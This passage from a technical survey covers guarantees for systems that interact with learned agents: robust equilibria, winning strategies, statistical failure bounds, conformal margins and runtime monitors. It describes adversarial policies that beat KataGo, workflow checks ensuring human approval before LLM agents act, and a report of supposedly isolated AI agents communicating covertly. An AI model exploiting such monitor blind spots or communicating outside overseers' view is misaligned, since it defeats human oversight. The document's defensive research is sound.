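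Halpern notes that for any k and t other than (1,0), some games have no robust equilibrium. Yu (2018), in *Does Nash Envy Immunity?*, gives an example in which two people each choose between a film and shopping. Both get 4 if they both see the film and 0 if they both go shopping. If they separate, the one at the film gets 1 and the shopper gets 3. Each person does better by seeing the film, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to see it. But if one goes shopping instead, the other's payoff falls from 4 to 1, so the equilibrium is not immune.

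The simultaneous bridge game has no immune equilibrium either. In (GO, YIELD), the ego vehicle's payoff falls from 1 to 0 if the other vehicle goes. In (WAIT, GO), it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 if the other vehicle yields. In the randomised equilibrium, it falls from 0.4 to 0.2 if the other vehicle always goes.

Yu proves that every two-player game has at least one immune profile, though it may not be an equilibrium. The proof gives each player a new payoff equal to the negative of the other player's original payoff, and takes a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game. Each player is then already doing as much harm as it can, so no deviation can make the other worse off. Immunity protects only the payoffs the players would get from the profile, which may be too low to be worth protecting. At the bridge, three profiles are immune: each vehicle goes 20% of the time, both always hold back, or both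 always go. If both always go, they crash every time, and the profile is immune only because neither can make the outcome worse.

Brenguier extends these ideas to games in which agents move simultaneously over infinitely many rounds and care about their average payoff. A *(k,t,r)-robust equilibrium* allows the other players to lose up to r when t players deviate. In the one-shot bridge game, r has to be 1 for either pure equilibrium but only 0.2 for the randomised one. The randomised equilibrium is therefore the most robust of the three by this measure, even though the vehicles crash in 36% of meetings.

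If strategies can use both memory and randomness, no algorithm can decide in general whether a robust equilibrium exists, even with three players, k = 1 and t = 0. For deterministic strategies, Brenguier turns the question into a search for a winning strategy in a two-player game. One player proposes an action for every agent. The other player can replace any of these actions, and the game records which agents departed from the proposal. A winning strategy for the proposer corresponds to a robust equilibrium. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved with polynomial memory but may take exponential time.

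The main difficulty with learned counterparts is choosing t, which limits how many players deviate but not how often. A network that errs in 2% of meetings will almost certainly deviate at some point in a long run, so t has to be at least the number of learned counterparts. If one network drives 20 vehicles, a single weakness could also affect all 20 at once. A proof with t = 1 suits a system in which one agent is a neural network and the rest are conventional programs.

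A trusted mediator, such as a controller that tells each vehicle when to go, can make robust equilibria possible where they would otherwise not exist. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which players can replace the mediator by exchanging messages among themselves. A group of n players can always do this, without knowing one another's payoffs, if n is greater than 3k + 3t, which means at least seven players when k = t = 1. With cryptography and a trusted system of public keys, three are enough if a small possible gain from deviating is acceptable.

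Abraham and colleagues suggest thinking of the t arbitrary players as rational players with unknown payoffs, a description that fits a network trained on someone else's reward well. But the remaining players have to run the message protocol correctly, and a driving policy trained by self-play has no such protocol.

### The cost of assuming nothing

The most common objection to winning strategies is that they sacrifice performance. Against the vehicle that yields 98% of the time, an ego vehicle that always goes gets an average payoff of 0.98, while one that always waits gets about 0.255. Waiting avoids a crash in 2% of meetings but gives up about three quarters of the payoff. An operator who can't accept crashes may be right to choose it, but a taxi service that always waited would perform poorly.

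Often no winning strategy exists, as in the repeated bridge game. On a two-way road, an oncoming car could swerve across the centre line too late for anyone to avoid it, so no driving strategy can prevent every crash. Designers then have to weaken the property or restrict C again, as assume-admissible synthesis does. If they restrict C, they must again check whether the network belongs to it.

When the other agents are learned policies, it is usually better to weaken the property. A designer could require only that the ego vehicle never enters an occupied bridge and can always stop before reaching one. The ego vehicle can meet both requirements through its own actions if its sensors and brakes work. These requirements don't prevent another vehicle from driving into it, but they hold regardless of which network controls that vehicle.

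### Actions missing from the model

"Every counterpart" means every strategy allowed by the model of the game. If the model omits something a real agent can do, that agent may lie outside C, even though C contains every strategy in the game. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. A proof that assumed their isolation would not have covered them.

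A verifier can guard against this by giving the counterparts more power in the model than they probably have. If the proof treats all the counterparts as a single player that sees the whole state, secret messages between them make no difference, because that player can already coordinate everything. The extra power makes a winning strategy harder to find. At the bridge, the best guaranteed payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.25 if the counterpart can see each random draw, because the ego vehicle then gains nothing by randomising.

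This precaution doesn't help with errors in the model's physics. If the bridge is icy and braking sometimes fails to reduce the ego vehicle's speed, three cells at top speed may not be enough to stop, and the computed winning region is too large.

### When the ego system is a network

A proof about a winning strategy applies only to an ego system that follows the strategy exactly. In large games, the ego system may be a network that has learned a near-optimal strategy. Attacks on Go programs between 2022 and 2024 are the best-known test of how far such a network falls short of a guarantee.

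Optimal strategies exist for Go, but with around 10¹⁷² possible states, nobody can compute one. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit, which suggests that a program far stronger than any person might also be hard to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this on KataGo by training a second network to play against a frozen copy of it. The second network learned only from its own turns. The attacker could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but could not read its weights.

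Wang and colleagues' first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo that prevented early passing and trained a new attacker against that version.

The second attacker discovered the *cyclic attack*. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, explains that the attacker builds a group of stones that KataGo surrounds, then surrounds KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo does not detect the danger despite many chances to save its group. The attacker won all 1,048 games when the defended program played without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. Even at 10 million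 steps per move, the original KataGo lost 72% of its games to this attacker.

The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to amateurs. It beat KataGo entirely because of a weakness in KataGo, and its win rate gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If the players alternate colours, an optimal strategy wins at least half its games on average against any opponent. KataGo won less than 5% of its games against the attacker, so its win rate was at least 45 percentage points below what optimal play guarantees, although it beats nearly everyone else.

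A follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had started some of its training games from examples of the cyclic attack. In the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. In the third, they built a new Go program using a different type of network, a vision transformer. The table shows how newly trained cyclic attackers did against each.

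| Defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on cyclic positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against attacks that the programs had already faced. After nine rounds, the defender won over 95% of games against earlier attackers when it used enough search. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 search steps per move. In this case, increasing search to 4,096 steps cut the attacker's win rate to 4%.

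The failure of the vision transformer suggests that the type of network did not cause the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* considers self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions in which it is weak. It also suggests that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The obstacle is the computing power needed to find them, since the nine rounds used 18 times as much on attack as on defence.

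More recent work has widened the search for such failures. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that, without training an attacker, looks for situations in which a multi-agent policy fails. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) studies models that generate chess moves. One of its attacks always plays the legal move most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one. These methods can prove that a weakness exists by finding it, but a search that finds nothing does not guarantee that there is no weakness. The Go results describe programs from 2022 to 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat.

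For a verifier, how many states a network gets wrong matters less than whether an opponent can reach one of them. If a network plays a winning strategy correctly in 99.99% of states, an opponent may still be able to steer every game into the remaining 0.01%. Engineers can avoid this by verifying the ego network directly, as Hosseini and colleagues did for small networks, or by checking its actions against a computed winning region as it runs.

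### Language models inside a fixed workflow

Allowing for every behaviour also works inside a single agent. Many language-model agents run in a *workflow*, a graph that fixes which steps can follow which. Some steps call the model, some call tools, some ask a person for approval, and some choose between branches based on the model's output. *AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026), one of the contract-based tools mentioned earlier, treats the model as *nondeterministic*, which means that the proof allows for every possible output without assigning probabilities. In game terms, the workflow is the ego system and the language model is the counterpart.

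The proof covers even a model that an attacker has manipulated, as long as the workflow restricts what happens next. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple check. To find out whether a person must always approve before the agent deletes an account, the tool removes all the approval steps from the workflow graph and searches from the start. If the search can still reach the deletion step, the tool returns the path as a counterexample. If not, every path to a deletion passes through an approval step, whatever the model outputs.

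To check rules about the order of events, the tool combines the graph with a small automaton that tracks the rule, and searches every combination of a workflow step and an automaton state. In Xavier and colleagues' benchmark of 18 workflows, the search never required more than 24 combinations. It found that a draft email could go out without human review, which ten random runs of the same workflow had missed. The tool also found structural defects in five of the workflows, such as a branch where an email agent wrote a reply but had no next step. But they wrote the workflows themselves and included defects deliberately, so these figures don't show how common such defects are in practice.

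What the tool proves is narrow:

- **Approval.** The proof shows that the workflow asks a person before a deletion, but not that the person will refuse a harmful one.
- **Termination.** One check establishes that every reachable step has some path to an exit. A model that always chooses to try again could still loop forever, so this is weaker than the liveness property "the agent eventually finishes".
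- **Content.** The tool doesn't check what the model writes, so an agent can follow every rule about order and still send a false or abusive email.

The tool also has to read the workflow correctly. In one of the four frameworks it supports, it identifies approval steps by looking for "human" in their names, so it can misclassify an approval step with another name as an ordinary model call. If the agent can change its own workflow during a run, engineers need to repeat the check after each change. Because the tool treats every branch as possible, it may report violations that could never happen, as methods that assume nothing about the counterpart usually do.

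*Lean4Agent* (2026) questions how useful structural checks are, because current models rarely make structural mistakes and a well-formed workflow can still do the wrong thing. For some tasks, engineers can extend the guarantee to content by checking each output before using it. Dantas and colleagues describe systems in which a language model writes a program along with formal conditions it should meet. The conventional verifier Dafny accepts the program only if it can prove that the program meets those conditions, so the guarantee holds whatever the model writes. This approach depends on the conditions expressing what the user wanted, and few tasks outside programming have conditions precise enough to check.

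Fang's experiments provide much weaker evidence than the approach itself. They measured how well several methods detected violations in recorded runs of an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo in 15 synthetic scenarios. The best version of AgentVerify scored 86.7%, while simple contracts on individual actions scored 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The version that monitored the agent during its run scored only 6.7%, because many violations took more steps than it could track. Checking a recorded run also doesn't show what the agent would have done if the model had given a different answer, which would require a search of the whole workflow. Even that search could not check some of Fang's 23 specifications, such as "responses to humans are never deceptive", because they depend on the content of the text.

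Other proofs about language-model systems make stronger assumptions about the model. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, studies agents that share data. For example, a booking agent might read a travel date of 14 June and book it, even though the user changed the date to 21 June while the agent was preparing the reservation. Khan wrote machine-checked proofs that a set of detectors finds every such anomaly and raises no false alarms, assuming that a model always gives the same output for the same input. This assumption suits systems that record and replay a model's outputs. But deployed models usually sample their outputs at random, and Khan acknowledges that the detectors may then miss anomalies. A proof that allows every possible output covers both deterministic models and models that sample.

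## Guarantees measured from observed behaviour

A guarantee against every possible counterpart is often unobtainable, and a guarantee against rational counterparts may not cover a trained network. Engineers can instead run the ego system many times with the actual network, count the failures, and calculate how often the pair could fail in future. They need no theory of why the network acts as it does, and they do not have to show separately that it belongs to C, because C contains only the network they tested. However, the guarantee is statistical and applies only under the test conditions.

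### Bounding a failure rate

Suppose engineers run the pair n times, and each run either satisfies the property or fails. A run has to end, so they can test a liveness property only if it has a deadline. Let p be the true probability of failure and p̂ the share of runs that failed. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far apart these are likely to be:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05, which gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 1,000 runs, t is 0.043, which matches the width of many intervals Adalat and colleagues reported for their trained agents. Halving the interval takes four times as many runs.

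An interval of ±0.043 is too wide for rare failures. If 20 of 1,000 meetings end in a crash, the true rate could be anywhere up to 6.3%. When no run fails, a direct calculation gives a much tighter bound. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of n clean runs would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. About 3,000 clean runs are therefore enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. With Hoeffding's inequality, the same conclusion would take about 1.5 million runs.

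Showing that the chance of a crash over 100 meetings is below 0.001 would take about 300,000 meetings without a crash. Unlike the bound based on regret, this test doesn't require a correct model of the counterpart's payoffs. Grouping the meetings into 3,000 runs of 100 is better than treating each meeting as a separate run, because it allows for errors that cluster within a run.

### What the bound assumes

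The bound holds only while both policies stay fixed. Retraining either network invalidates it, and so can learning during operation, for example when a language-model agent records past encounters and changes its behaviour in response.

The runs must also be independent. If engineers carry out all 3,000 runs on one overcast day, the network that fails to yield whenever the sun is low could pass every run, because the engineers have in effect sampled the weather only once.

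Finally, the conditions in operation must match those in the test, including the partner. 3,000 clean tests with a vehicle from the same training run don't show that the ego vehicle is safe with a vehicle from a different training run. Ordinary tests also give little evidence of how a policy will perform against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses, as the attacks on KataGo showed.

With 95% confidence, the method gives a wrong bound at most one time in 20. This matters when engineers choose among several networks. Suppose they test 20 networks whose true failure rates are all just above 0.1%. Each has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Requiring about 6,000 failure-free runs from each network would restore 95% confidence for the whole set.

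### Adding up the failures of several agents

A system with many agents has too many combinations to test, so engineers want to certify each agent separately and combine the results. If agent 1 fails its specification with probability at most δ1, and agent 2 with probability at most δ2, the probability that at least one fails is at most δ1 + δ2, so both specifications hold with probability at least 1 − δ1 − δ2. The failures don't have to be independent, because adding the two probabilities can only overcount the runs in which both agents fail. With 20 agents that each fail at most 0.1% of the time, all the specifications hold together at least 98% of the time.

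Kalagarla, Low and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, used this rule to plan for two robots on a grid. Each robot had to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle with a probability of at least 0.9, so both would succeed with a probability of at least 0.8. The method planned for each robot separately, assuming that the other would meet its own specification with the required probability but otherwise act to minimise their shared reward. On an eight-by-eight grid, the method took 57 seconds, compared with nine and a half hours for planning both robots together, and achieved 98.6% of the optimal reward.

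These probabilities came from a known model, not from tests. The rule was easy to apply because neither robot could affect the other's movements. They could even occupy the same cell, so each robot's bound held whatever the other did.

Vehicles at the bridge affect each other. Suppose two companies each build a vehicle that always goes first, test it with a partner that always yields, and see no crash in 3,000 runs. Adding the upper bounds from the two tests suggests a failure rate of at most 0.2%, but when the two companies' vehicles meet, they crash every time. The addition rule is valid only if both probabilities refer to the same system, and here they refer to different ones.

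Before adding the bounds, engineers therefore have to check whether each one was established under the conditions the other agent creates. They could test the two agents together, but would have to repeat the test for every new pairing. Alternatively, they could establish a bound for each agent that covers whatever the other might do within its contract.

### Training against the worst neighbour

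Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, train controllers to provide such a bound. Each component of the system has its own task, and a small automaton tracks its progress. A controller can see how far its neighbour's task has progressed but not the neighbour's exact state. At each step of training:

1. An imaginary opponent chooses what the controller observes about its neighbour, within what the neighbour's specification allows.
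2. The controller chooses an action.
3. The opponent chooses the worst exact state for the neighbour that is consistent with the observation.

If one controller succeeds with probability at least v1 in this game, and the other with probability at least v2, then both tasks succeed with probability at least v1 × v2. The proof uses induction on the number of steps. Given the current states of both components, the random outcomes of their next moves are independent, so the probabilities multiply. For example, if each controller succeeds with probability at least 0.9, both tasks succeed with probability at least 0.81.

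Kazemi and colleagues tested the method on three problems. In the first, two agents had to swap places on a four-by-three grid without colliding, and they learned to pass on opposite sides. In the second, the temperature in each of 16 rooms in a ring had to stay between 17 and 23 degrees for 40 steps and reach the range from 21 to 22 at some point. The rooms were identical, so the method had to train only one controller for all of them, and training took ten minutes. In the third, nine traffic lights had to keep each queue to at most 20 cars for 100 steps. Each light's controller observed only whether its neighbours' queues were below 10 cars, between 10 and 20, or above 20. Training for this problem took 100 minutes.

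The theorem requires the true worst-case values of v1 and v2, but in the larger problems neural networks learned them only approximately. Kazemi and colleagues therefore checked the room and traffic controllers with 1,000 simulated runs at each stage of training. Even if all 1,000 runs succeeded, the failure rate could still be 0.3%.

The bound is also hard to apply to another company's network. Engineers would need to know that network's success rate against the worst permitted neighbour, and observing the network in ordinary traffic doesn't measure that rate.

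### Contracts for agents that take turns

Another way to make the conditions match is to let only one agent act at a time. Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, split a team's task into subtasks. A contract sets a time limit and a minimum probability of success for each subtask, along with a rule for choosing what comes next. Any agent that meets these requirements can do the subtask, so engineers can replace one agent without retraining the others.

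While one agent carries out its subtask, the others follow an *idle policy*. The framework assumes that idle agents neither change the environment nor interfere with the active agent, so testing one agent while the others idle reproduces the conditions it will face in the team. If every agent meets its own contracts, the team meets the combined contract. Each subtask's minimum success probability must hold from every state in which the subtask can begin, so the minimums can be multiplied along a sequence. For example, if each of six subtasks succeeds with probability at least 0.99, the whole sequence succeeds with probability at least 0.94.

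The assumption suits their main example, a maze in which a king, a knight and a rook press plates to open gates. The pieces can share a cell, so an idle piece never blocks another, but an idle vehicle on a single-lane bridge could block the only route. The framework also determines which agent acts next, whereas two vehicles would have to agree on the order themselves. Klukas and Neary leave simultaneous subtasks and interfering agents to future work.

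Their algorithm alternates between assigning subtasks, training the agents that fall short and measuring their success again. In the maze, pieces sometimes slipped into lava. After about 940,000 training steps, the king succeeded in only 55% of tests of reaching the throne and 1% of tests of pressing the first yellow plate. The algorithm then switched to another route and gave some of the subtasks to different pieces. Multiplying the final success estimates for the six subtasks on this route gives about 0.96.

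On three other cooperative tasks, with five training runs per task, the teams succeeded in every final test. But each trained team had only 50 final tests, and 50 successes in 50 tests can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 6%. In a timing trial, three comparison methods took roughly 7 to 11 times as long.

The evidence for the individual contracts is also limited. Klukas and Neary estimated each success rate from 128 episodes, which gives an interval of ±0.12, and they note that these estimates don't certify the worst case. The episodes began in randomly chosen states, so the estimates measure average success. If a subtask could begin in 100 different states, showing that it fails at most 1% of the time from each would take about 757 failure-free runs per state, or roughly 76,000 in total.

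### A safety margin around a prediction

So far, the tests have measured how often a finished ego system fails. *Conformal prediction* uses test runs earlier, to decide how much room the ego system should leave around another agent. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the standard procedure. For a 90% guarantee from 99 recorded runs, it works as follows:

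1. A predictor forecasts the path of the other vehicle.
2. For each recorded run, engineers find the largest distance, at any step, between the vehicle's actual and predicted positions.
3. They sort the 99 distances and take the 90th smallest as the margin. Suppose it is 1.5 metres.
4. If the vehicles must stay 2 metres apart, the ego vehicle plans to stay at least 3.5 metres from the predicted position at every step.

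The guarantee follows from how the errors rank. If the next run comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 runs. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so at most 1.5 metres. This reasoning holds regardless of the other vehicle's goals or the predictor's accuracy, although a poor predictor makes the margin wider.

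The 90% is an average over all the sets of runs that engineers might have recorded, so the margin from a particular set may hold less than 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that their margin holds at least that often, they need to use an error ranked higher in size. With 1,000 runs, the basic procedure uses the 901st smallest error, while Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to raise the rank to the 939th. A 99.9% guarantee with 95% confidence requires about 3,000 runs and uses the largest error, by the same calculation as for 3,000 clean runs.

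### When the margin changes the other agent's behaviour

The argument about ranks requires *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the runs, including the new one, does not change their joint probability. Independent runs under unchanged conditions satisfy this requirement. However, using the margin changes the conditions, because the ego vehicle drives differently and the other vehicle reacts. The recorded errors describe reactions to the ego vehicle's earlier driving.

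*Who Moved My Distribution?*, by Binny and Dixit (2025), calls this an *endogenous distribution shift*, because a change inside the system causes it. Recording new runs may not solve the problem, since the new data lead to another margin, which changes the ego vehicle's driving again.

Suppose the ego vehicle uses a margin of r metres and calibrating on new runs would give a margin of 3 − 0.5r. A wider margin keeps the ego vehicle further away, so the other vehicle reacts less and is easier to predict. Starting from zero, repeated calibration gives 3, 1.5, 2.25 and 1.875 metres, approaching 2. At 2 metres, calibration returns the margin already in use. This is a *fixed point*, and a guarantee calibrated there applies to how the ego vehicle actually drives.

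If the other vehicle reacts more strongly, so that new runs produce a margin of 5 − 1.5r, the fixed point is still 2 metres. But starting from 1.8, the margin moves further from the fixed point each time, to 2.3, 1.55 and then 2.675. Averaging the old and new margins changes the rule to 2.5 − 0.25r, which converges.

### Repeating the calibration

Binny and Dixit repeat the calibration until the margin stops changing much, averaging each new margin with the previous one to avoid large swings. They prove that, without the averaging, the process converges to a single fixed point if two sensitivities have a product less than 1. One is how much the margin changes when the distribution of paths changes, and the other is how much that distribution changes when the margin changes.

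The method was tested in simulations with two and three vehicles. Success meant reaching the goal within 30 seconds without a collision. The target was for at most 15% of actual positions to fall outside the margin with two vehicles and at most 10% with three.

| Vehicles | Method | Positions outside the margin | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No margin | – | 43% | 57% |
| 2 | One calibration | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
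| 2 | Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Repeated, with a retrained predictor | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
| 3 | No margin | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| 3 | One calibration | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| 3 | Repeated calibration | 11.0% | 1% | 87.5% |
| 3 | Repeated, with a retrained predictor | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

Calibrating only once with two vehicles made the margin so wide that the ego vehicle sometimes got stuck. With three vehicles, all using margins, actual positions fell outside the margins four times as often as the target allowed. Repeating the calibration brought the error rate much closer to the target, and also retraining the predictor each time brought it below the target.

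The convergence condition matters in practice. With three vehicles and no retraining, the process met its stopping rule after four rounds, but the margins started changing again when Binny and Dixit let it continue. A small change between rounds therefore doesn't show that the margin has settled. The guarantee applies only at the fixed point, and the first round uses no margin, so engineers would have to run the early rounds in simulation.

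The vehicles in these tests planned their movements by solving an optimisation problem at each step, and only the predictor was a neural network. The results don't show whether learned driving policies would react gradually enough for the process to converge.

### Margins that allow for a reaction

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues provide a guarantee in every round, including those before convergence. They assume that if the ego system's controls change by at most d at any step, the other agents' positions change by at most βd. Adding βd to the measured margin then covers the reaction to a new plan.

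The new plan itself depends on the new margin, so they also need a limit on how much the plan changes when the margin does. Multiplying this limit by β gives a single number, κ. If r is the old margin and q is the margin measured from the latest runs, the new margin r′ has to satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

When q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In a test with drones, the starting margin r was 8 metres, the first measurement q was about 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. The next margin was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or about 3.82 metres. The sixth was close to 1 metre.

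The method needs a starting margin that is already safe, a κ below 1 and a planner that can find a path respecting each new margin. The convergence proof requires κ to be below 1/3, so it doesn't cover the drone test, although the margins did settle in that test. Each round has up to a 5% chance of producing an invalid margin. Over five rounds, the probability that every margin is valid is at least 75%, and over 20 rounds this lower bound falls to zero.

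In one of the two tests, a simulated pedestrian moved away from an approaching car, while the predictor assumed a straight path. In the early rounds, recalibrating without the correction produced margins that almost never contained the pedestrian's whole path. With the correction, the margins met the 90% target throughout and shrank to about 0.78, compared with a required separation of 0.8 between the car and pedestrian. A single calibration gave a smaller margin and plans that scored better on the planner's objective, but the pedestrian's path nearly always left the margin.

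The drone test is more relevant to learned agents, because five other drones used trained navigation policies. The corrected method let the ego drone make more progress towards its goal than the alternatives. No method caused a collision, since the other drones had learned to avoid collisions, so the test doesn't show that the correction prevents crashes.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also calibrated a separate 90% margin for each of the five drones and used the largest. The addition rule then guarantees only a 50% chance that all five drones stay within that margin at once. Calibrating each margin at 98%, or scoring each run by the largest error among all five drones, would raise the guarantee to 90%.

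The limit on reactions is an assumption about the counterpart, so C now contains every counterpart that reacts no more strongly than β allows. A learned policy may satisfy this limit only if β is very large. If a tiny change in the ego vehicle's speed makes the other vehicle switch from YIELD to GO, the other vehicle could be 20 metres from where it would otherwise have been a few seconds later. Small differences can also grow over time. If the gap between two possible paths grows by 10% per step, a small push repeated at each of 50 steps can produce a gap more than 1,000 times the size of a single push. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating β from data when no proven limit is available, but the guarantee then depends on that estimate.

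### Calibrating a team

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Cherenson and Panagou (2026), extends this approach to teams of cooperating robots that have no central computer. Robots on the same mission affect one another's errors, so treating each robot as a separate data point would violate independence. The method instead gives each mission one score per type of robot, so only the missions have to be independent. The robots calculate the margins by exchanging messages with their neighbours. If they stop before the calculation has converged, the margins may be wider than necessary but are still valid.

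Designers can allow some robots to exceed their margins. In a target-tracking test, one robot in five could do so, and the requirement had to hold in at least 90% of missions. For a robot chosen at random, this guarantees a success rate of only 72% (0.9 × 0.8).

The method also needs a limit on how much the scores change when the margins change, and a safe margin to fall back on when no new margin meets the conditions. In a test with six drones carrying a load, Cherenson and Panagou derived this limit from the drones' controllers and known bounds on the disturbances. After five rounds of 500 missions, the margins held in 99.93% of missions for the light drones and 96.11% for the heavy ones, against a target of 90%. A team's designers can calculate this limit because they know how every robot works, but they rarely know how another company's network works.

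In another test, ground robots and drones moved in formation around obstacles. Without the correction for reactions, the share of missions within the margins fell below the target, and more robots hit obstacles after the first update. A version that calibrated each robot separately also missed the target for the drones after the fifth round, because it accounted for changes in a robot's own margin but not in its teammates' margins.

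## Runtime monitors and shields

Tests and proofs describe a counterpart before the ego system interacts with it. A *monitor* is a program that checks a run as it happens and reports whether a property has been violated, satisfied or is still undecided. If the property is a contract's assumption, the monitor shows whether the counterpart's behaviour has stayed within C so far. It needs no access to the counterpart's weights, reward or training history. Whether monitoring protects the ego system depends on what that system can still do when the assumption fails.

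### From a formula to a verdict

A standard construction converts a temporal-logic formula into an automaton, a machine that updates its state as it reads each step of the run. For the formula "the other vehicle stays off the bridge until the ego vehicle has crossed", the automaton starts in an "undecided" state. It moves to "violated" if the other vehicle enters first, or to "satisfied" if the ego vehicle finishes crossing first, and then stays in that state. In general, a monitor reports violation or satisfaction only if every possible continuation of the run would lead to the same verdict.

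A monitor can detect any violation of a safety property, but it usually can't decide liveness properties. It can confirm "the other vehicle eventually crosses" once that happens, but it can never report a violation. It can do neither for "the other vehicle yields infinitely often." If a proof assumes that the other vehicle will eventually take its turn, a monitor for that assumption can never raise an alarm when the vehicle is deadlocked. To catch deadlocks, the designer has to add a deadline, and the monitor will then sometimes flag a vehicle that was only slow.

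Alarms can also come late for practical reasons. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a monitor that avoids building the whole automaton. The monitor stores the formula that the rest of the run must still satisfy and rewrites it after each step, so the computation per step does not grow with the length of the run. It reports a violation when the formula simplifies to "false". These reports are never wrong, but they may come some steps after the violation became inevitable.

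### Monitoring a contract's assumption

A contract proof shows that a component meets its guarantee G if its assumption A holds. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) add a monitor that raises an alarm if A is violated. The monitor runs inside the component and has access only to the inputs the component reads, so they check before deployment that no input satisfying A can trigger an alarm.

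The monitor can still miss violations. For example, a program might calculate distance travelled from a stream of GPS points, each on its own line with a time, latitude and longitude. One version reads the numbers one at a time. If a new sensor adds altitude to each point, this version reads the altitude as the next point's time, and the monitor will probably raise an alarm because some value falls outside its permitted range. Another version reads whole lines. If the line breaks disappear, it reads the first point, ignores the rest and calculates the wrong distance without any alarm. A vehicle's monitor has a similar limitation, because it has access to the other vehicle's position and speed but not to what the network will do next.

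A monitor also needs an assumption precise enough to check. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery. They found that researchers rarely state assumptions in a precise, testable form and seldom make their assumptions about neural components explicit.

### Raising the alarm in time

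Detecting a violation restores a safety guarantee only if the ego system is still in the winning region when the alarm sounds. The winning region is the set of states from which the ego system can stay safe however the other agents behave. The contract keeps the ego system safe until the assumption fails. If the contract also covers the step in which the assumption fails, as Abadi and Lamport's version does, the ego system can then switch to a winning strategy, which needs no assumption.

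An ego system that meets this condition is safe against every counterpart, so its normal behaviour and its fallback together form a winning strategy. A monitor therefore can't guarantee the safety of an ego system that had no winning strategy at the start. The monitor improves performance by letting the ego system act on an optimistic assumption for as long as it still has a safe fallback.

Adding an approach phase to the bridge game shows how demanding the condition is. Suppose both vehicles start 12 cells from a two-cell bridge at the top speed of 3 cells per step. As before, a vehicle can change its speed by one before each move, so it needs three cells to stop from top speed. The ego vehicle plans to cross without slowing, on the assumption that the other vehicle will start braking at a certain distance and continue until it stops. A monitor checks the other vehicle's speed after each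 step.

| The other vehicle must start braking with | If it never brakes, the alarm sounds when the ego vehicle has | If it brakes, then speeds up again |
|---|---|---|
| 9 cells left | 6 cells left and can stop | No crash |
| 6 cells left | 3 cells left and can only just stop | Possible crash |
| 3 cells left | 0 cells left and can't stop | Possible crash |

The three-cell rule, the most natural assumption because the other vehicle needs only three cells, triggers the alarm too late to help. The ego vehicle has already passed its point of no return when the monitor detects that the other vehicle has not slowed. The six-cell rule works against a vehicle that never brakes, but it fails against a learned policy that slows for one step and then accelerates, because the ego vehicle has passed that point by the time the other vehicle accelerates.

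Only the nine-cell rule meets the condition. When the ego vehicle has its last chance to brake, a counterpart that has obeyed this rule is still six cells from the bridge and moving at speed 1. Even at full acceleration, the counterpart would be one cell short of the bridge when the ego vehicle leaves it.

This early warning comes from a stronger assumption, which excludes many counterparts that would have stopped safely. For an ego vehicle that always goes, the weakest assumption is only that the other vehicle stays off the bridge while the ego vehicle is on it, so the monitor wouldn't report a violation until the moment of the crash.

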